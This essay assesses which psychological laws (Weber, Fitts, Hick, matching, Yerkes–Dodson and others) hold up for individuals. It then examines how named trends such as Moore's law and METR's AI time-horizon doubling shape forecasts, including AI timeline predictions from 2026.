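S. S. Stevens rejected Fechner's assumption that all just-noticeable differences feel equally large in 1957. He asked people to assign numbers directly to their sensations, and found that the numbers followed a power law a·I^b, where I is the intensity of the stimulus. The exponent b was about 0.33 for brightness, 1 for the length of a line and 3.5 for electric shock. The averages formed straight lines on a log-log plot, often over several factors of ten.

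Stevens's power law fits individuals less well than group averages. Experiments in the 1960s found that many people's judgments departed systematically from a power function. Stevens combined people's numbers with geometric means. If everyone follows a power function, this gives another power function with the average exponent, but it can also smooth away bends that differ from person to person. Teghtsoonian found in 1971 that exponents are smaller for senses with a wider range of stimuli, as if people used roughly the same spread of numbers whatever they were judging. Stevens's exponents therefore partly describe how people use numbers.

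Weber's law can't settle whether the brain's response to a stimulus is logarithmic or a power law, because both can produce it. How well people tell two stimuli apart depends on the slope of the response divided by its noise. For a stimulus of intensity I, a logarithmic response with constant noise gives a ratio proportional to 1/I, which is Weber's law. A power-law response I^b has a slope of b·I^(b−1), so the ratio is also proportional to 1/I if the noise grows in proportion to the response. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli developed this argument in 2024 and showed that measurements of discrimination and of reported magnitude can be reconciled in one framework. Fechner's logarithmic curve may still describe some internal response, but most researchers have abandoned it as a law of what people report.

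### Fitts's law of aimed movement

In 1954 Paul Fitts asked people to tap back and forth between two metal plates as fast as they could. The time per movement rose as

a + b·log₂(2D/W),

where D is the distance between the plates and W is their width. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds the same time. In his tapping experiment D/W ranged from 1 to 64. Designers of computer interfaces have since used the law, usually with log₂(D/W + 1), for mice, touchscreens and eye trackers.

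Fitts's law says that movement time rises with the logarithm of D/W, the distance to a target divided by its width. It holds well for individuals if the researcher averages many movements at each setting. Its exact form is less certain. In 1988, Meyer and colleagues derived a square root in place of the logarithm by assuming that people make one main movement and one correction. If a movement takes 0.3 seconds when D/W is 2 and 0.7 seconds when it is 32, the logarithm gives 0.50 seconds at 8 and the square root gives 0.43. At 512, far outside the usual range, they give 1.1 and 2.3 seconds. As Meyer's theory allows more corrections, its formula approaches the logarithm.

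Gori and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the difficult targets in Fitts's design also tend to be the distant ones, so a model based mainly on distance can fit almost as well as Fitts's model. When people point at things in everyday use, with no instruction to hurry, their times are far more scattered, and the law describes their fastest movements better than their typical ones. Within the laboratory range, Fitts's law is still one of the most reliable results in psychology.

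### Hick's law of choice

William Hick, who served as his own main subject, reported in 1952 that the time to choose among n equally likely signals, for n up to ten, rises as b·log₂(n + 1). Ray Hyman extended this in 1953 to signals with unequal probabilities and confirmed it in four people, each tested for many sessions. When the pairings of signal and response are unfamiliar, each doubling of the number of choices adds about 0.15 seconds.

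Hick's law has always concerned individuals, but its slope depends heavily on the task. When the response is natural, such as pressing with whichever finger feels a vibration, reaction time hardly rises from two choices to eight. Practice also reduces the slope. Seibel reported in 1963 that after tens of thousands of trials, people responded to 1,023 patterns of lights almost as fast as to 31. A slope of 0.15 seconds per doubling would have made them about three quarters of a second slower on the larger set. Longstreth argued in 1988 that the law fails beyond eight choices.

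In a 2018 review, Proctor and Schneider treated Hick's law as well replicated, and its slope as informative because it changes with practice and with how well the response matches the signal. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the law has little relevance to menu design, where people mostly search for an item rather than react to a signal.

### The matching law

In 1961, Richard Herrnstein gave three pigeons two keys to peck, each of which released grain at unpredictable times. Each key's share of the pecks matched its share of the grain, so a key that supplied 90% of the grain received about 90% of the pecks.

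Later experiments mostly found a weaker preference, which researchers call undermatching. In 1974 William Baum proposed a generalised form,

B₁/B₂ = c·(R₁/R₂)^s,

where B is the rate of pecking and R is the rate of reward. This is a power law in ratios, and Herrnstein's version is the case c = s = 1. Typical values of s are about 0.8. At that value, a key that pays nine times as often as the other receives 5.8 times as many pecks, or 85% instead of 90%.

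The generalised law fits individual animals well over the usual range of reward ratios, about 1:10 to 10:1. Researchers disagree about more extreme ratios. People in laboratory versions have lower and much more variable values of s, possibly because they respond to instructions and guesses about the experiment as well as to rewards. McDowell concluded in a 2013 review that the evidence had falsified the original theory and supported the modern one, which has the added exponent.

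### The Yerkes–Dodson law

In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter the brighter of two boxes, using electric shocks to punish mistakes. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, the mice learned faster as the shock grew stronger, across the whole range of shocks tested. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, a medium shock worked best. Yerkes and Dodson tried each strength on only a handful of mice.

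In the 1950s psychologists generalized this to claim that performance rises and then falls as arousal increases, peaking at lower arousal for harder tasks. Teigen's 1994 history traces how writers replaced shock with motivation, then arousal, anxiety and stress, but kept the name. The claim gives no formula and no unit for arousal, so a researcher can place almost any result on one side of the peak or the other.

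Workplace evidence for an inverted U between stress and performance is weak. Muse, Harris and Feild reviewed 52 studies in 2003 and found that job performance usually fell as stress rose, while very few showed an inverted U. They added that many of the studies hadn't covered a wide enough range of stress to test it fairly. There is better evidence for an inverted U between momentary alertness and performance. In 2024 Beerendonk and colleagues used pupil size to track small, spontaneous changes in arousal during perceptual tasks, and found that performance was best at middle levels in both vision and hearing. Their results provide little evidence about the effects of deadlines, exams or punishment.

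### The verdicts

| Law | Form claimed | Evidence from individuals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Noticeable change proportional to intensity | Strong | Survived, away from the faintest stimuli |
| Fitts | Movement time rises with the log of D/W | Strong, over many movements | Survived, with small changes to the formula |
| Matching | Choices match rewards | Strong in animals, variable in people | Survived in changed form, with an exponent below 1 |
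| Hick | Choice time rises with the log of n | Good for up to eight choices | Survived in changed form, with a slope that practice can flatten |
| Forgetting | Retention falls as a power of time | Mixed | Survived in changed form, as a decay that slows, often with a floor |
| Practice | Response time falls as a power of trials | Mostly against | Holds only for averages; individuals are closer to an exponential, often delayed |
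| Stevens | Reported sensation is a power of intensity | Mixed | Holds mainly for averages |
| Fechner | Sensation grows with the log of intensity | Weak for reported sensation | Not supported as a law of what people report |
| Yerkes–Dodson | Performance peaks at medium arousal | Good only for momentary alertness | Not supported as a general law |

Weber's law, Fitts's law and the generalised matching law have the best records. Experimenters can test all three on the same person or animal hundreds of times under the same conditions, then average within that individual, so differences between individuals can't create the curve. This isn't possible for practice and forgetting, because a person goes through a given course of either only once. Repetition isn't enough, though. Stevens and Hick could also repeat their measurements, but Stevens's exponent still changed with the range of stimuli,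 and Hick's slope with the amount of practice.

The same three laws also use ratios of two quantities in the same units: a change to an intensity, a distance to a width, one rate of reward to another. Their form is therefore the same in inches or centimetres. Arousal has no unit, and reported sensation is measured only in numbers that each person chooses. Three cases are too few to show that these laws lasted because they use ratios, and even these laws have been reliable only within the ranges that experimenters tested.

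## What does naming a regularity do to forecasts?

Writers kept the name of the Yerkes–Dodson law while they replaced its variables, as Teigen (1994) describes in his history of it, *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for all Seasons*. Trends in technology also keep their names while their variables change, and people use those names to make forecasts.

Psychologists now use the word "law" sparingly. In 2002 Teigen searched a century of journal abstracts for it, and a contributor to the philosophy discussion *they myth of psychological laws* cites his survey as evidence that psychologists very rarely appeal to laws, and even more rarely use them as explanations. Psychology textbooks published between 1885 and 1996 cited more theories over time, but not more laws. None of the nine laws in the previous section became famous after 1981. AI researchers have since revived the word, mostly in the phrase "scaling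 laws".

### What the short version leaves out

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted five points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. Adding components to a chip makes each one cheaper until defects ruin too many chips, and Moore was tracking the number at which the cost per component was lowest. He forecast 65,000 components by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

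Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, reports that Moore redrew the graph in 1975 using only "complex" circuits, meaning chips close to the limit of what factories could make. It had no points between 1965 and 1968, because chip designs in those years lagged behind the factories. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* with a label that left out the word "complex". Readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth, although the missing chips would have fallen below the line.

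METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described this as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months. But with METR's recent slopes of about 0.6, doubling the horizon divides an agent's odds of failing a given task by only 1.5. An agent that fails 20% of tasks of some length would fail about 14% of them after a doubling.

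The doubling time has changed too. Newsroom America attributes the newer figure, a doubling every four months, to the original plot. A reader of that article wouldn't know that the rate had been revised, just as Noyce's readers didn't know about the missing chips.

Many people see only the short version. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of the graph, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously. These examples show that the range and error bars can get lost, but nobody seems to have counted how often, and the examples don't show whether people who read the full paper make better forecasts.

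### A trend that firms plan around

In 1975 Moore also predicted that doubling would slow to about every two years by 1980. He expected this because a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, seemed likely to use silicon so efficiently that clever design could add little more. But background radiation disrupted these chips, and they failed. The slowdown came almost immediately instead of five years later. Moore was right about the new rate but wrong about its timing and cause, and people continued to describe the old and new rates as one law.

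Moore told an interviewer that he didn't think anyone was planning their business around his forecast in 1975. That changed as the industry settled on a few products and manufacturing methods and foreign competitors entered the market. From 1992, the US Semiconductor Industry Association published roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would require and when. Makers of lithography machines and chemicals could then invest on the same schedule as the chip companies, to avoid losing sales by being late or having no customers by being early.

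Moore eventually said his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", according to van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Historians mostly agree. Mody's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's phrase and calls the law an engine rather than a camera. The publisher Penguin summarises Mody's book as treating the law less as a prediction than as a self-fulfilling prophecy that needed enormous investments of capital and people. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* also argues that nothing about the trend was inevitable.

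Mollick gives the best quantitative evidence. Before about 1980, people revised Moore's law every few years. The pace then held for almost two decades. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from that period and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. The fitted curve explained 76% of the variation.

A shared target would produce the steady pace of Moore's law, but so would stable manufacturing methods, which arrived at the same time. There is no chip industry without a Moore's law to compare against. Mollick notes that people only labeled the trend with a doubling time afterwards. If doubling had taken 30 months, that would probably have become Moore's law. The name had some effect on the pace, but nobody has measured how much.

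When firms treat a trend as a target, it continues for as long as they find it worth paying for. Even if a curve fits the past points well, those points contain almost no information about when the firms will stop. The last international semiconductor roadmap came out in 2016, after the cost of keeping to the schedule had risen for years.

AI developers could treat METR's chart as a target in a less useful way. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the chart's tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from a collection with published descriptions. Many of the tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. A developer could raise its model's horizon by buying training data for just those kinds of task. The post doesn't show that any developer has done so.

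Chip companies that hit Moore's target had put more transistors on a chip, but a developer that trains on tasks resembling METR's might raise its model's time horizon without making the model much better at anything else.

### The half-life

"Half-life" comes from radioactive decay, in which an atom's chance of decaying in the next second doesn't depend on its age. Applied to AI agents, the term suggests that errors occur at random and at the same rate throughout a task. Ord proposed this in 2025 as a default assumption that evidence could overturn, and withdrew it in February 2026 for reasons covered in the section on task length. Later work showed that METR's data can't establish how the error rate changes within a task, so neither the constant rate nor the mechanism that replaced it has much support.

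The term "half-life" is still used in writing about what agents cost, where the choice of curve matters a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, and a company wants to give it a 40-hour task. A half-life gives a 0.4% chance of success, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 gives 5%, and METR's curve with β = 0.6 gives 22%. The project looks hopeless under the half-life, but worth trying on a few different tasks under METR's curve. For a 15-minute task the error goes the other way, with 3% failures under the half-life and 8% under the Weibull.

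A neutral name such as "constant-hazard model" would have made the assumption visible. "Half-life" is easier to remember, but it also gives the claim some of the authority of physics, where researchers have tested the mechanism on enormous numbers of atoms.

### A claim precise enough to be wrong

Ord's half-life claim lasted less than a year because Hamilton could test it by adding one parameter. A vaguer claim, such as "agents struggle with long tasks", would have fit any data.

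*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows the same benefit on a larger scale because it gave numbers and dates. That August, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A reader in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), compared this with the scenario's fastest-growing curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. The reader did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and so counted the result as strong evidence against that curve.

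Lifland and Kokotajlo then graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The first estimate depended on how they averaged. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Critics' claims can also be checked. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the habit of extrapolating straight lines on graphs, but its author later added "It looks like I was wrong!" at the top. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. Todd's "continuation of trend" numbers for the end of 2026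 were also too low.

In all these cases, the numbers and dates made the test possible. The name helped people find the claim and agree on which one they were arguing about.

### Two forecasts from November 2026

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

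Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. They combine it with METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to get a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

They then extrapolated several quantities:

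| What they extended | Shape | Superhuman researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research judgement | Straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Extension of the recent trend | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | Straight line in the rate of increase | July or December 2027 |
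| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | Simulation | February 2027 |

The dates share evidence about a single company over less than a year, so they are not independent confirmation. The last row keeps only a small minority of simulated futures from a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues say that they hurried, that they couldn't establish why the model was wrong, and that the staff estimates may be too optimistic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other prominent people revising their timelines after the same METR report, so several recent forecasts may rest on one estimate.

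Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts fail on real work. Because METR's suite is nearly saturated, he estimated newer models' METR horizons from the capabilities index. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own researchers' tasks and 41 times Google's, for the same models. By this method, the best model available on 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

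In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI classifier judges whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. The report groups tasks by how long they would take a person and leaves out those with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The first two rows below show figures for success without human help from OpenAI's second report, published in November, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve through those figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

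| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed and is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison. Someone who quotes "the time horizon" without its success level could use these data to support either side.

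The last row is uncertain because 16 minutes is far below the range of the two groups, and two points can't show whether the curve bends. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so researchers may just have learned which tasks to delegate.

Naam responds in an addendum to critics who have suggested that some of the tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks set a minimum failure rate, which affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 40% of October's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 2.4 hours. That would shrink the gap with 26.7 hours from about a hundredfold to elevenfold. So impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, but only if researchers often delegate them.

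Anthropic may also be well ahead of the other two companies, which would help the forecasters. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google, although agents had automated some parts. A single horizon also hides large differences within a company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

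Much of the argument is about numbers that nobody measured directly:

| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 46% | Real tasks that a classifier scored, with estimated human times |
| Anthropic's pace, 1.9 times normal (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's comparison of benchmark results with the past trend, on clearly defined tasks |
| AI's share of that speed-up, about 80% | METR's judgement, partly from evidence Anthropic redacted |
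| Naam's 26.7 hours | A conversion from a different index |
| Superhuman researcher in 2027 | Extrapolation and judgement |

Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do reliably on research tasks, at least at OpenAI and Google. The forecasters' dates could still be right, because the November forecast rests mainly on the pace of research at Anthropic, which can rise even if people still check most of the agents' work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in the field. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI has.

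### Does the word itself change predictions?

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a label. A direct test would show people the same data points under different captions, such as "law", "exponential trend" or no name at all, and compare their forecasts and the width of the ranges they gave. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Related experiments have had mixed results. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series, and often two thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. In 2020 Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people underestimated the spread of a disease less when they read its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate.

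The wording of a rate can change predictions, and describing growth in doubling times may make forecasts more accurate if the growth continues. But if a curve is easier to extend, people can also extend it past the point where it holds. Neither experiment tested whether people become more confident when they hear that a pattern is a law.

### How to report a named trend

A regularity's name should include the condition people most often leave out. "The 50% horizon on METR's checkable tasks" is clumsy, but a reader can't mistake it for a measure of AI in general. If the rate changes, the name should also include the date, so people can distinguish the seven-month doubling of March 2025 from the four-month doubling of 2026.

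The statement should also give the range of the data and the alternative curves the author tried. For METR's trend, the horizons run from seconds to many hours, and S-curves with a high ceiling fit about as well. A reader can then see how far a forecast about month-long tasks extends beyond the data. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* doubts that the trend will hold that far, or that the horizon is even a coherent quantity at that scale.

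Authors should say in advance what result would refute the trend, and check that their measurements could detect it. The top of Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, about 5.5 times the estimate. If later intervals are that wide, growth would have to stop for about ten months before a single new result could contradict a four-month doubling, even if the starting point were exact. A faster test would require more long tasks with measured human times.

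Authors who change their minds should put the correction on the original page as well as in a new one, because people will keep linking to the page where they first found the name.
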